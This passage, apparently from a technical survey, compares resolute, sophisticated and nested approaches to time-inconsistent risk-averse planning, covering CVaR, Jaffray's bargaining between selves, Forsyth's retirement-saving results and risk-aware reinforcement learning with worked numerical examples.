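The agent dislikes unknown odds, so suppose it gives red its true weight of 1/3 but black and yellow only 1/4 each. After heads, it values the bet on red at 33.3 and the bet on black at 2 + 25 = 27, so it bets on red. It does the same after tails. A sophisticated agent therefore expects 33.3 from going up. Going down is worth 1 + 33.3 = 34.3, because the coin makes the overall chance of winning exactly 1/3. The agent goes down, although going up and betting on black or yellow would have paid 1 more in every case.

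Here the later selves do gain from cooperation. After either heads or tails, the bet on black is worth 27, while the agent would have held a bet worth 26 if it had gone down. Each later self would do better still by breaking the plan and betting on red, but an agent that expects this never goes up.

In the small tree, the self at B loses by cooperating. An agent that expected to break its plan would take the sure 0.3, while an agent at B that judges going left afresh values it at −2. The benefit goes to the agent that wins the 2. McClennen's own example has the same problem if one draw decides the result in both branches, because the self that has to gamble on $2,500 could have had a sure $2,401.

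In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) called McClennen's book groundbreaking but took an intermediate position that distinguishes between these cases. He held that a plan binds an agent only as long as continuing with it is better than what the agent could have expected without adopting it. In the urn example, the bet on black passes this test, since 27 is more than 26. Going left at B fails it, since −2 is less than 0.3. An agent that accepts Gauthier's test can foresee this at A, so it has to take the 0.3 or pay for a device.

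Passing the test does not show that betting on black is rational, because the agent could do better still by betting on red. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Practical Rationality and Preference*, Derek Parfit argues that it is not always rational to act on a disposition it was rational to form. It may be rational to become someone who bets on black after heads, because only such an agent will go up. But once the coin has landed, the agent has already had that benefit.

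It is also unclear how a resolution works. If it prevented the agent from going right, it would be a commitment device, and the tree should show it as an extra option at A. If it changed what the agent wanted at B, the agent would have no temptation to resist. If it does neither, the agent has to act against its preference at the moment of choice.

An agent can benefit from unreliable resolve if it knows how unreliable that resolve is. If the agent expects to keep its resolution with probability r, the CVaR of gambling is 0.7r, so it should gamble if r is above 3/7 (about 0.43). At r = 0.8, the gamble is worth 0.56, and the agent would pay at most 0.14 for a commitment device.

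Karni and Safra treat the selves as players in a noncooperative game whose solution is sophisticated choice. Jaffray doubts that the comparison holds, because the selves are parts of one mind, share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from each other. In the small tree, however, the sophisticated agent turns down the gamble because it knows exactly what it would do at B, so ruling out bluffing would not change its choice.

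### Bargaining between selves

Jaffray does not assume that the selves will cooperate without limit. His 1999 procedure gives them a common goal, which is to avoid dominated plans, and a tolerance τ, the most that any self will give up for it. A plan is dominated if another does at least as well whatever happens and better in some case. The procedure has four steps:

1. List some undominated plans. Any plan that uniquely maximises the average payoff under some set of probabilities, real or invented, is undominated, and ordinary dynamic programming can find it.
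2. At each of the last choice nodes, find the listed plan that looks best from there on. Strike out every plan that looks worse than this by more than τ.
3. Move back one stage and repeat with the remaining plans.
4. At the first node, choose the remaining plan that looks best by the agent's own criterion.

In the small tree, all three policies are undominated. The sure payoff, for example, has the highest average if B has a probability of 0.9 and left fails half the time. At B, right is worth 0 and left is worth −2. With a tolerance below 2, the self at B rejects the plan to go left, and the agent takes the sure 0.3, as a sophisticated agent would. With a tolerance of 2 or more, the self at B accepts the plan, and the agent chooses it at A. This minimum tolerance equals the penalty that would make the agent go left.

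In the urn example, going down is dominated, so it never appears on the list. The agent goes up, then bets on black or yellow if its tolerance is at least 6.3 (the difference between 33.3 and 27) and on red if its tolerance is lower. Going up and betting on red is undominated, but the agent values that plan at 33.3, less than the 34.3 it assigns to going down.

The procedure can also fail to find any plan. Suppose the list contains only two plans. The first bets on black after heads and red after tails, and the second bets on red after heads and yellow after tails. With a low tolerance, the self after heads rejects the first plan and the self after tails rejects the second. Jaffray suggests starting with a longer list. He also describes a stricter version that keeps only the best plan for each available action at each node, which saves computation but discards more plans.

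Jaffray's 1998 paper shows that the selves have to accept or reject whole plans. He tried a weaker commitment, which he called justifiable choice, where each self may take any action that belongs to at least one undominated plan. This stops the agent from paying to avoid information. But Jaffray gives an example in which every action belongs to some undominated plan, and the selves still end up with a dominated plan because they combine actions from different plans.

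Any cooperation of this kind makes the choice at one node depend on the rest of the tree, so the agent can no longer find its best plan by solving each node separately. Wakker's recipe for resolute choice is to list every plan, calculate each one's distribution of outcomes, choose the best distribution and follow that plan throughout. A tree with twenty choice nodes and two options at each has more than a million plans, while working backwards takes only twenty comparisons. Jaffray's procedure keeps the work manageable by using dynamic programming to build a short list, but the list may omit the plan the agent would like best at the start. Tracking a target avoids this problem for CVaR but enlarges the state, and other criteria may have no such short summary of the past.

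## Sophisticated choice: planning around one's later decisions

An agent that arrives at B with no commitment device, no resolve and no target from A will go right. It can still foresee this at A and choose accordingly. Sophisticated choice does so by working backwards:

1. At each of the last choice nodes, find the option the agent will prefer once it is there, by the criterion it will then apply.
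2. Treat these later choices as fixed.
3. Move back one stage. For each option, work out the distribution of final payoffs it will produce, given the later choices, and pick the option whose distribution scores highest.
4. Repeat until the first node.

In the small tree, with CVaR at level 0.1, the agent will go right at B. Gambling at A therefore has a CVaR of 0, and the agent takes the sure 0.3.

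| Agent | Plan made at A | What it does | CVaR it expects | CVaR it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Gamble, then left | Gamble, then left | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sophisticated | Sure payoff | Sure payoff | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Naive | Gamble, then left | Gamble, then right | 0.7 | 0 |

Planning with a nested objective also works backwards, but it applies the risk measure to the values of later nodes, whereas the sophisticated agent applies it to final payoffs.

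### What foresight cannot recover

The precommitted agent chooses among all three policies, while the sophisticated agent chooses only among those it will carry out, which excludes gambling and then going left. Knowing this lets the sophisticated agent avoid a gamble that would turn out badly, but it doesn't change what happens at B.

With only two successive decisions, the sophisticated agent never does worse than the naive one by the initial criterion, ties aside. Both make the same choices at the last nodes, and the sophisticated agent makes the best first choice given those later choices.

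With more decisions, a sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one by the criterion both held at the start. Suppose an earlier chance event leads to A with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays 2. Before this event, the worst tenth of cases is everything from A onward, so CVaR is the average payoff from A. The precommitted agent gambles at A and then goes left, for a value of 1.87. The naive agent gambles at A and then goes right, for 1.80. The sophisticated agent foresees what it would do at B, so it takes the sure payoff of 0.3 at A.

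### The case for planning this way

A sophisticated plan needs no enforcement or willpower, because no later self has a reason to depart from it. It also gives the agent an accurate forecast of its later choices. For an agent that cannot bind itself, 0.7 is the value of a policy it will not follow, so the agent should ignore that figure when comparing the gamble with the sure payoff.

Eckstein, Eskandani and Fan (2014), in *Multilevel Optimization Modeling for Risk-Averse Stochastic Programming*, argue that all multistage planning should start from sophisticated choice. They add a constraint to the agent's problem requiring the planned decisions in every possible later situation to be optimal by the criterion in force there. They prove that the agent then never has a positive incentive to abandon its plan, whatever risk measures it uses. If the measures are already dynamically consistent,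 solving the constrained problem also solves the ordinary one.

The agent can therefore keep CVaR of its final wealth as its criterion at every stage. Eckstein and colleagues consider the unconstrained alternative indefensible, because the agent may then base its first decision on a later one that will look like the worst available when the time comes to make it. The plan to gamble at A and go left at B is an example.

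### A game between successive selves

One can describe the sophisticated agent as a series of selves, one for each decision point, who share the final payoff but judge it from different positions. Robert Pollak refined Strotz's analysis in 1968, and in 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari recast the problem as a game among these selves. A solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a plan from which no self would gain by deviating, given what the later selves will do. Eckstein and colleagues call the game a "Stackelberg game" against oneself, after a model in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's response.

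In a finite tree without ties, working backwards gives exactly one solution. Ties can produce several solutions, or none if the agent has a continuous range of options. Suppose the agent at A can set itself a penalty for going right at B, and that each unit of penalty lowers the payoff by 0.1 in every case. Any penalty above 2 makes the agent go left, and the value of the gamble rises towards 0.5 as the penalty falls towards 2. At exactly 2, left and right are both worth −2 at B. If the agent then goes left, the best penalty is 2 and the gamble is worth 0.5. If it goes right, a penalty of 2 does not make it go left, and there is no best plan because for every penalty above 2, a slightly lower one is better.

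Eckstein and colleagues' constraint requires the later decision to be one of the best available at that point and lets the earlier self choose among ties. This restores a solution here, but it assumes that an indifferent agent at B will do what the agent at A wanted.

### When each self acts for only a moment

Many finance models let an investor trade continuously, which makes equilibrium harder to define. Changing a portfolio for a single instant has no effect on final wealth, so no self could gain by deviating alone, and every plan would count as an equilibrium.

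Hu, Jin and Zhou (2020), in *Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time*, follow the usual solution, which they trace to a 2006 paper by Ivar Ekeland and Ali Lazrak. The self at time t controls a short interval from t to t + ε, and everyone after that keeps to the plan. Write J for the value of the plan by the criterion at t, and J_ε for its value if the self at t deviates during the interval. The plan is an equilibrium if, for every time t and every deviation,

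lim sup (J_ε − J)/ε ≤ 0 as ε shrinks to zero.

Dividing by ε makes the effect of a short deviation visible, but the test detects only gains at least proportional to ε. It misses a gain of ε², because ε²/ε also shrinks to zero, even though the self would be better off deviating for any short interval. Mathematicians therefore call a plan that passes this test a weak equilibrium. A strong equilibrium requires that no deviation brings any gain once the interval is short enough. Every strong equilibrium is also weak, but a plan that passes only the usual test may still leave some self with a small reason to depart from it.

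The difficulty doesn't arise if the investor trades on fixed dates, since each self then controls a whole period. Forsyth (2020) therefore uses yearly decisions in *Multiperiod Mean Conditional Value at Risk Asset Allocation*. He adds that it is not obvious that the discrete-time solutions approach the continuous-time equilibrium as the periods shrink to zero.

### Investors with rank-dependent utility

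Hu and colleagues solved the continuous problem for rank-dependent utility, the family of preferences that includes spectral risk measures. The agent has a utility function u and a weighting function w that distorts probabilities. If utility is never negative, the value of final wealth X is

J = ∫₀^∞ w(P(u(X) > y)) dy.

When w(p) = p, this is expected utility. People tend to inflate the small probabilities of very good and very bad outcomes, and an agent who does this is inconsistent over time. Suppose a share price moves ten times, each time up or down with equal probability. At the start, the chance that it only goes up is about one in a thousand, and the agent greatly inflates it. After nine moves, the chance is either one half or zero, and the agent distorts it little.

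The solution resembles Robert Merton's classic 1969 model of an investor with expected utility. What matters in that model is the market price of risk θ, the expected extra return per unit of volatility. The sophisticated agent invests as if it had expected utility with the same function u, but faced a price of risk of λ(t)θ(t) instead of θ(t). Hu and colleagues derive the factor λ from a function that summarises the weighting:

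h(x) = E[w′(N(ξ)) exp(xξ)],

where ξ is a standard normal variable and N its distribution function. Let Λ(t) be the total of λ²θ² over the time remaining. Then

λ(t) = √Λ × h(√Λ) / h′(√Λ).

Without distortion, h(x) = exp(x²/2) and λ is 1. The worked example uses w(p) = N(N⁻¹(p)/√2), which inflates both tails equally. This gives h(x) = exp(x²), so h′(x) = 2x exp(x²) and λ is one half at all times. An investor with exponential utility who would hold $150,000 in shares without distortion therefore holds $75,000. λ depends on the market and the weighting function but not on the utility function.

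The derivation starts from a guess about the form of the answer, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that other equilibria may exist. They knew of only one paper, from 2017, that addresses uniqueness for a problem of this type in continuous time.

Their conditions also exclude CVaR, which corresponds to linear utility and w(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α). The weighting function must be smooth and strictly increasing, but CVaR's has a kink and gives no weight to outcomes outside the tail. A further condition affects cautious agents more generally. The slope h′(0), which is positive if the agent weights bad outcomes more than good ones on balance, must fall to zero towards the final date at least as fast as the square root of the remaining time. If the weighting stays constant and h′(0) is positive, the only solution of the equation is Λ = 0, and the agent never takes any risk.

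A version with yearly decisions and CVaR shows why. Suppose an investor decides at the start of each year whether to hold one unit of an asset for that year. The yearly gains are independent and normal, with a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The worst tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. Holding the asset for thirty years is therefore worth

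30 × 0.06 − 1.755 × 0.15 × √30 = 0.36,

so a precommitted investor gets at least this much. But holding it for a single year is worth 0.06 − 0.26 = −0.20. In the last year, the investor will refuse. Foreseeing this, the investor faces the same one-year choice in the year before and refuses again, and so on back to the start. The sophisticated investor never buys the asset, although holding it throughout would have been better by the criterion at the start.

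Shorter periods make this worse, because the average gain shrinks in proportion to the length of the period, but the spread shrinks only with the square root of that length. An agent that can revise its plan more often may therefore end up with a worse plan.

### The difficulty of finding the plan

Working backwards is quick if the tree lists every option. It is much harder if the first decision is a set of quantities, such as how much of each product to order, that affects what the agent can do later. The agent has to know how its later self would respond to every possible first decision, and a small change in the first decision can change that response abruptly.

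Eckstein and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard with only three stages, even if all costs and constraints are linear and the number of scenarios is finite. The result holds for CVaR and for mean-semideviation, which subtracts from the average a multiple of the expected amount by which outcomes fall below it. NP-hard means that a method guaranteed to solve every case quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a quick method. Their proof starts from one of these problems, which is to determine whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same total.

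The proof first shows how a disagreement between two selves can encode a yes-or-no choice. The first self picks a number u between 0 and 1 for each item on the list, and the later self picks the largest number that exceeds neither u nor 1 − u. The later self's number is a penalty for the first self. The first self can avoid this penalty only by setting each u to 0 or 1, which assigns the item to one of two groups. A second penalty applies to any difference between the group totals, so the combined penalty can be zero only if an equal split exists.

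In that game, the two selves have opposite aims for the later choice. Eckstein and colleagues then show that a much milder conflict is enough, where the selves differ only in how heavily they weight one block of costs. Mean-semideviation produces this conflict in a problem with three final outcomes. At the start, two of the outcomes are better than average, so the first self weights them by their probabilities. Once the agent reaches the branch containing those two, one is worse than the branch's average, and the later self gives the better one less weight. The selves at A and B in the small tree disagree for a similar reason.

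The precommitted version with CVaR is an ordinary linear program because a single planner makes all the decisions together. A sophisticated plan is therefore harder to compute than a precommitted one for problems of this type. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Eckstein and colleagues found the exact optimum of some three-stage supply-chain models with a standard commercial solver.

### Thirty years of saving

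Forsyth compared the two approaches for a worker who saves for retirement from age 35 to 65. Each year the worker adds $20,000 and divides the savings between a US share index and Treasury bills, without borrowing. Forsyth fitted a model of returns that allows for sudden crashes to data from 1926 to 2017. The worker maximises CVaR at level 0.05 plus κ times the average final wealth.

The third strategy in the comparison keeps 40 per cent in shares throughout. Forsyth set κ at 0.1 for the precommitted investor and 2.5 for the sophisticated one, so that all three strategies have about the same median. The results are in thousands of dollars, adjusted for inflation:

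| Strategy | CVaR, α = 0.05 | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 683 | 1,067 | 2,433 |
| Sophisticated | 530 | 1,079 | 1,341 |
| Constant 40% in shares | 598 | 1,084 | 1,162 |

The worker pays in 600 in total. In the worst 5% of cases, the sophisticated plan returns less than that on average, while the precommitted plan returns more. The sophisticated plan also does worse than the constant mix throughout the lower half of the distribution, even though its objective includes a measure of tail risk and the constant mix isn't chosen to optimize anything.

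Matching the medians explains part of this. With κ = 2.5, the sophisticated investor puts a lot of weight on the average. Its plan scores 530 + 2.5 × 1,341 = 3,883 on that objective, compared with 3,503 for the constant mix. The precommitted plan scores 6,766 on the same objective, even though Forsyth optimised it for a different κ.

Forsyth explains the weak result with a theorem about an investor who starts with a lump sum and adds nothing. Doubling the investor's wealth doubles every possible outcome, and so doubles both CVaR and the average, which leaves the best share to hold in stocks unchanged. This holds for the last self, and then for each earlier one in turn. The sophisticated investor's plan therefore depends only on the date, not on how well the investments have done. With yearly contributions, the plan depends only weakly on wealth once the savings are large compared with the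 contributions still to come.

The precommitted investor has a fixed target of about $807,000, the b in the formula for CVaR. Once its savings are safely above that target, it can take more risk, which is why its average is so high. The sophisticated investor in effect sets a new target every year, in proportion to its current wealth. Forsyth considers this unreasonable. Someone with $1 billion might worry about ending up with less than $50 million, which is 5% of their wealth, while someone with $1 million might worry about ending up with less than $500,000, which is 50%.

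The figures for the sophisticated plan are less reliable than the others. As Forsyth refined the grid for his calculation, the plan's average fell from 1,746 to 1,455 and then to 1,343, and he lacked the computer memory for a finer grid. He estimates the remaining error at about 9 per cent, too little to close the gap in CVaR. However, the example of the yearly investor suggests that an exact solution might hold far fewer shares. The precommitted plan must do better on the initial objective because its investor chooses from more policies. The sophisticated plan need not do worse than the constant mix, so that result depends on the accuracy of the calculation.

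### A disaster level fixed in money

Dang and Chen (2025), in *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization*, blame the choice of risk measure for such results and not the requirement of consistency. They replace CVaR with the buffered probability of exceedance. CVaR fixes the size of the tail and measures its average, while the buffered probability fixes the average and measures the size of the tail. The investor names a disaster level D in dollars, and the measure is the share of worst cases whose average outcome is D. Lower is better. In terms of a target b, it is

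bPoE_D(Z) = min over b > D of E[(b − Z)⁺] / (b − D),

with a value of 1 if the average of all cases is D or less.

In the small tree, gambling and then going left has a CVaR of 0.7 at level 0.1, so its buffered probability at D = 0.7 is 0.1. Now suppose the agent sets D at 0.5:

| Policy or action | Seen from A | Seen from B |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, then left | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Gamble, then right | 0.13 | 1 |
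| Sure payoff | 1 | not available |

The agent at B also prefers left, because going right is certain to leave it at 0, below the disaster level. The sophisticated agent can therefore gamble at A and go left at B, as the precommitted agent does. With D = 0.2, both agents take the sure 0.3, which rules out disaster.

Dang and Chen prove that buffered probability and CVaR lead to the same plans for precommitted investors, if one chooses the weight on average wealth to match, but not for sophisticated investors. Using 88 years of US market data, they found that sophisticated plans based on buffered probability closely resemble the precommitted ones. These plans also did better than sophisticated CVaR plans with the same average at the 5th and 95th percentiles and in CVaR, though their median was noticeably lower.

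The difference arises because each self can move the target b freely under CVaR, so the target follows current wealth. Under the buffered probability, each self can also choose a new b, but the cases below it must still average D. If the investor's wealth doubles, CVaR still covers the worst twentieth of cases, whereas the share of cases that average D shrinks. An investor using the buffered probability therefore responds to good and bad luck, much as a precommitted investor with a fixed target does. Plans can still be inconsistent, because each self keeps some freedom to change b.

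This works only if every later self accepts the same D. The sophisticated agent has to carry D forward instead of b from A. If it chose a new disaster level each year in proportion to its current wealth, it would lose this response to luck, just as the sophisticated CVaR investor does.

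## Nested objectives: measuring risk again at every step

An agent can also avoid the conflict at B by switching to a nested objective, which applies a risk measure at every step to the risk-adjusted value of the next step. The agent then never evaluates the distribution of its total payoff. The agent gives up reduction, as Grant, Kajii and Polak do in their response to Hammond. Gagne and Dayan credit nested objectives to a 2006 paper by Andrzej Ruszczyński and Alexander Shapiro and to Ruszczyński's 2010 work on MDPs.

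If ρ is the one-step risk measure and R_t the reward at step t, the value of a stream of T rewards is

R_1 + ρ(R_2 + ρ(R_3 + … + ρ(R_T) … )).

An agent that can choose its actions works backwards from the last step. Its value in state s at step t is

V_t(s) = max over actions of { r + ρ(V_{t+1}(s′)) },

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state, which is random.

In the small tree, a nested agent with CVaR at level 0.1 takes the sure 0.3, as the sophisticated agent does. The two agents can disagree when several chance events follow a choice.

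### A policy that needs no memory

Nested objectives are consistent because the one-step measure is monotone: it never falls when the value of some next state rises. So if two plans have the same immediate reward, and the first is worth at least as much as the second in every possible next state, the first is also worth at least as much now. Improving the action at a later node therefore cannot lower the value at the start, and the agent can find a best policy by choosing the best action at each node separately. When it re-plans at B, it repeats a calculation it already made at A and gets the same answer.

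Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, cite a proof that, conversely, any time-consistent evaluation must have the nested form if it is monotone, gives a stream of zeros the value 0, and counts a reward the agent already has at face value. The average and the entropic measure also have this form, since their nested and static values are the same.

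For the policy to depend only on the current state, the one-step measure must also depend only on that state and the probabilities of the next state. Past rewards then add the same amount to the value of every remaining plan, and branches that did not occur no longer affect the calculation. Unlike an agent with a static CVaR objective, a nested agent does not have to remember a target when it moves from A to B.

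### An opponent with a new limit at every step

The earlier reading of CVaR as the lowest average under reweighted probabilities extends to every coherent risk measure. One can picture an opponent who does the reweighting and who, for CVaR at level α, may multiply any probability by up to 1/α. Under a nested objective, the opponent reweights the next state's probabilities after each action, with the full limit available again every time:

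V_t(s) = max over actions of min over q of { r + Σ q(s′) V_{t+1}(s′) }, with q(s′) ≤ p(s′)/α.

Static CVaR limits the opponent to a factor of 1/α over each complete path, so the factors at separate steps cannot compound beyond that limit. The opponent can still exceed 1/α at one step if a small enough factor at another keeps the product within the limit. In the earlier example, a bet available only at B loses 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise wins 1. The static opponent halves the probability of reaching B and then multiplies the probability of losing there by twenty, which makes a loss at B certain and gives the bet a value of −0.05. The nested opponent can multiply the probability of losing by at most ten, so the bet is worth 0 at both B and A.

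### Rectangular sets of models

Economists met the same problem in the multiple-priors model, where an agent judges each plan by its lowest expected utility over a set M of distributions. In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found the condition under which such an agent can plan consistently. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, state the condition for a problem with two stages, where the agent first learns which of two events has occurred. Dynamic consistency and consequentialism both hold if and only if M has the form

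M = { pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₂ : p between p_min and p_max, μ₁ in M₁, μ₂ in M₂ }.

Here p is the probability of the first event, and M₁ and M₂ contain the distributions the agent considers possible after each event. Epstein and Schneider call such a set rectangular. It contains every combination of a first-stage probability and a pair of second-stage distributions, just as a rectangle contains every combination of horizontal and vertical coordinates within its bounds.

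The set of distributions that defines static CVaR in the small tree is not rectangular. It contains a distribution in which the agent is certain to reach B, and another in which going left is certain to fail, but none in which both are certain. Adding the missing combinations lowers the value of the plan to gamble and then go left. The value falls from 0.7 to −2, which is the plan's nested value.

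A set that is rectangular for one order of events may not be rectangular for another. If the agent learned first whether left would fail and then whether it had reached B, it would need a different set. Rectangularity therefore makes worst-case planning consistent only when the order in which the agent learns things is fixed.

Savochkin and colleagues looked for a similar condition in the smooth ambiguity model, which applies a concave function φ to the expected utility under each distribution and averages the results, rather than taking the lowest expected utility. They prove, under some technical conditions, that an agent unsure of the probabilities at both stages can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism only if φ is exponential. Even then, the agent's ranking of prospects within each event must not depend on the probability it gives that event. This result resembles Kupper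 and Schachermayer's for the entropic risk measure.

### A remote loss

Suppose the agent loses 5 only if three successive events all happen, each with probability 0.1. The loss then has probability 0.001, and the static CVaR at level 0.1 is 0.001 × (−5) / 0.1 = −0.05.

The nested calculation starts after the first two events have happened. The loss then has a 10 per cent probability and makes up the whole tail, so the position is worth −5. One step earlier, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of reaching that position, so the value is again −5, and the same holds at the start. A nested agent would therefore accept a sure loss of 4 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5.

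In Gagne and Dayan's version of the tree, the agent chooses at B between the gamble and a sure loss of 4. They added a chain of this kind to both actions. From A, the loss of 5 has a probability of one in ten thousand. The nested agent takes the sure loss and turns down a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 2.

The nested value depends on when the agent learns each result. If it learns the results of all three events at once, the value is −0.05. If it learns the first result alone and the other two together, the value is −0.5, and if it learns them one by one, the value is −5. The agent would give up as much as 4.95 in value to learn all three at once instead of one by one, even if it has no decisions to make in between.

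In many planning problems, the length of a step is only a modelling choice. An asset in the previous section had independent yearly gains with a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The static CVaR of its total gain over thirty years, at level 0.1, is 0.36. The nested value with yearly steps is 30 × (0.06 − 0.26), or about −6.1, which is more than nine standard deviations below the average total gain. With monthly steps, the nested value of the same asset falls to about −25.6.

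### More stages and constant hazards

Gagne and Dayan simulated a process that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1 at each of several stages. At a level α of at least 0.1, one stage has a CVaR of 1 − 0.2/α, which is negative if α is below 0.2. The nested value is the sum of these single-stage values, so below that level every extra stage makes it worse, even though each stage is favourable on average. For α = 0.1, the values are:

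| Stages | Average | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.2 | −2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.42 | −3 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.88 | −4 |

Static CVaR rises as stages are added because a run of losses becomes less likely, whereas the nested calculation assumes a loss at every stage. Gagne and Dayan suggest that some people may be extremely cautious because they divide a problem into many small steps and judge each step's risk separately.

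In the survival problem from an earlier section, the agent earns 1 if it survives every step, and it has a constant probability 1 − γ of dying at each. Under nested CVaR, as long as α is greater than 1 − γ, the agent values the reward as if this probability were (1 − γ)/α. If the true probability is 5 per cent and α = 0.1, the agent acts as if it had an even chance of dying at every step, so the value is 0.5 for one step and 0.25 for two. The agent in effect discounts the reward at a constant rate, which is the form of discounting that keeps plans consistent over time.

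In this problem, the nested agent is less cautious than one with a static objective. The probability of dying over two steps is 0.0975, so death makes up almost all of the worst tenth of cases. Static CVaR is therefore 0.025, and the nested value is ten times as high. Measuring risk at every step exaggerates a disaster that requires bad luck at several steps, because each step increases the disaster's weight and these increases multiply. When one unlucky step is enough, static CVaR can be stricter. The same level α therefore does not mean the same caution under both objectives.

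### Milder versions

Defenders of nested objectives can reply that the extreme values come from using a strict level at every step, and that the recursion allows a different level at each step. In the example with three events, a level of 0.464 (the cube root of 0.1) limits the opponent to a total factor of ten and brings the value back to −0.05. For the two steps of the small tree, the corresponding level is 0.316. Going left at B is then worth 0.05, so the agent gambles and goes left. This is also the best policy under the static objective, although the agent values it at 1.38 instead of 0.7. The right level depends on the number of steps, so a planner who divides the problem into more steps has to choose a new level.

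Another option is a milder one-step measure. Ruszczyński and Zhang discuss mean-semideviation, which puts a weight κ of at most 1 on the expected shortfall below the average. They also recommend the expected worst result of a small batch of N draws. With κ = 1 or N = 2, the opponent can at most double a probability at each step, and the remote loss is valued at −0.034 under either measure. Evaluating the loss all at once gives −0.010, so evaluating it in three steps multiplies it by about 3.4, compared with 100 for CVaR at level 0.1.

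In the small tree, the expected worse of two draws is 0.43 for going left at B, more than the 0 for going right. The gamble is then worth 1.70, close to the 1.75 that results from applying the measure once to the whole policy. The agent gambles and goes left without a target, resolve or a commitment device. The factors still compound, though, and even a limit of two per step allows a total factor of 1,024 over ten steps.

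A planner can also apply the risk measure to only one source of uncertainty. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2021) considers an agent that does not know the parameters of its MDP, such as the rate at which customers arrive. The agent keeps a probability distribution over them and updates it after each observation. At every step, it averages over random outcomes for each possible set of parameters, then applies CVaR to those averages. Its caution should therefore fade as it learns the parameters. It needs some memory, because its state has to include its current beliefs.

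When the probabilities are known, dynamic programming for a nested objective needs only the original states. This gives even a planner who would prefer a static objective a practical reason to accept a nested one.

### What a nested value means

Rojas and Lee (2025) say in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that nested measures are typically hard to interpret, while static ones are easy. A nested value of −5 is a tail average of values that are themselves tail averages. One cannot calculate it from the distribution of total payoffs alone, because two plans with the same distribution may have different nested values.

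Nested CVaR is easier to interpret by imagining an opponent who changes the model's probabilities. A nested CVaR of −5 is the lowest average payoff the opponent can cause if it can make any next state up to ten times as likely as the model states, separately at every step. This suits an agent that distrusts its model and has no reason to expect errors at different steps to be related. It is too pessimistic if one unknown quantity affects every step, because it lets that quantity take a different value each time. Static CVaR suits an agent that trusts its model and only wants to limit bad totals.

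### Learning from samples

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program can try an action once and use the value of the next state as an unbiased estimate of the average. This doesn't work for a risk measure, since a single observation contains no information about spread. Ruszczyński and Zhang describe a solution for CVaR that treats a target b as part of the action. The program then learns from r + b − (b − V(s′))⁺/α, whose average it can estimate from single observations.

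Their own method uses the batch measure. The program draws N possible next states from a simulator and takes the worst, or mixes the worst with the average of the batch. It represents the value of each action as a weighted sum of d features of the state and action, and improves the weights after every episode. Ruszczyński and Zhang prove that over K episodes of H steps, the program's total shortfall from the best policy is, with high probability, at most of the order of

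d^(3/2) × H × N^(H−1) × √K,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The term N^(H−1) comes from the compounding of the opponent's limits. With batches of two, it is 8 for four steps and 128 for eight. They add that exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable in general, since other researchers have proved it for the entropic measure.

They tested the program on a problem in which eight jobs of random value arrive one by one, and each must go to a different worker. The reward for each assignment is the job's value times the worker's weight. At each step, the objective gave equal weight to the average outcome and the average of the worse of two independent draws. They could also derive the best policy for this objective. If F is the true probability that a job's value falls below some amount, this policy maximises the average reward as if that probability were F + ½F(1 − F). For example, it treats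 the chance that a job is worth less than the median as 62.5 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

Over 10,000 test episodes, the cautious program's average total reward was 0.7 per cent lower than that of a program that maximised the average (2.432 compared with 2.449), and its standard deviation was 3.8 per cent lower (0.585 compared with 0.608). Ruszczyński and Zhang say the difference is small because this problem offers little control over risk.

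In a second problem, the program divided three units of capital among five investments with unknown returns. Over four stages, the cautious program's results varied less and sometimes had a higher average, especially when it started with poor estimates. Ruszczyński and Zhang suspect that caution compensated for errors in their simple features. Over eight stages, the usual trade-off returned, and the cautious program had both a lower average (12.96 against 13.01) and a lower standard deviation (2.34 against 2.41).

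The experiments support the method less strongly than one might expect from the proof. To save time, the cautious programs used a shortcut that recalculates most past decisions only occasionally, and the proof does not cover this shortcut. Both problems also have eight steps or fewer, so they do not show how well the method works over long horizons, where the bound grows fastest.

### Tasks without an end

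Rojas and Lee consider agents that keep learning indefinitely while their surroundings change. They argue that such an agent must assess risk with a finite memory and keep responding to new observations. A static measure fails because it either needs the entire history or ignores everything after some final date. They also reject nested measures, arguing that time consistency prevents later observations from changing how risky one outcome looks compared with another.

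The argument against nested measures seems too strong. Time consistency constrains the agent's present ranking only when one plan is at least as good as another in every situation that could come next. For example, a nested agent can rank a bet on heads equal to a bet on tails before a toss and prefer one of them afterwards. The argument is stronger when the environment changes in ways the model did not include, because the values the agent calculated in advance no longer apply.

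Their alternative, which they call an ergodic risk measure, relies on a recent stretch of observations and does not strictly enforce time consistency. In their main example, the agent maximises the long-run average of the CVaR of its reward at each step. This objective never applies CVaR to its own earlier results, so the caution does not compound. But it also does not account for how losses are grouped, so two policies with the same long-run distribution of rewards per step score the same, even if one policy's losses come in long, ruinous runs.

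Rojas and Lee tested a learning program with this objective on a task with two states, red and blue, where the program chooses which state to enter at each step. At first, red gave a reward of about −0.7, while blue gave about −1 or −0.2 with equal probability, so blue had a better average but a worse tail. In the first test, the program learned to stay in blue at level 0.9 and moved to red after the level dropped to 0.1. In the second test, the level stayed at 0.25 while the rewards changed twice, and the program found the state with the better CVaR each time.

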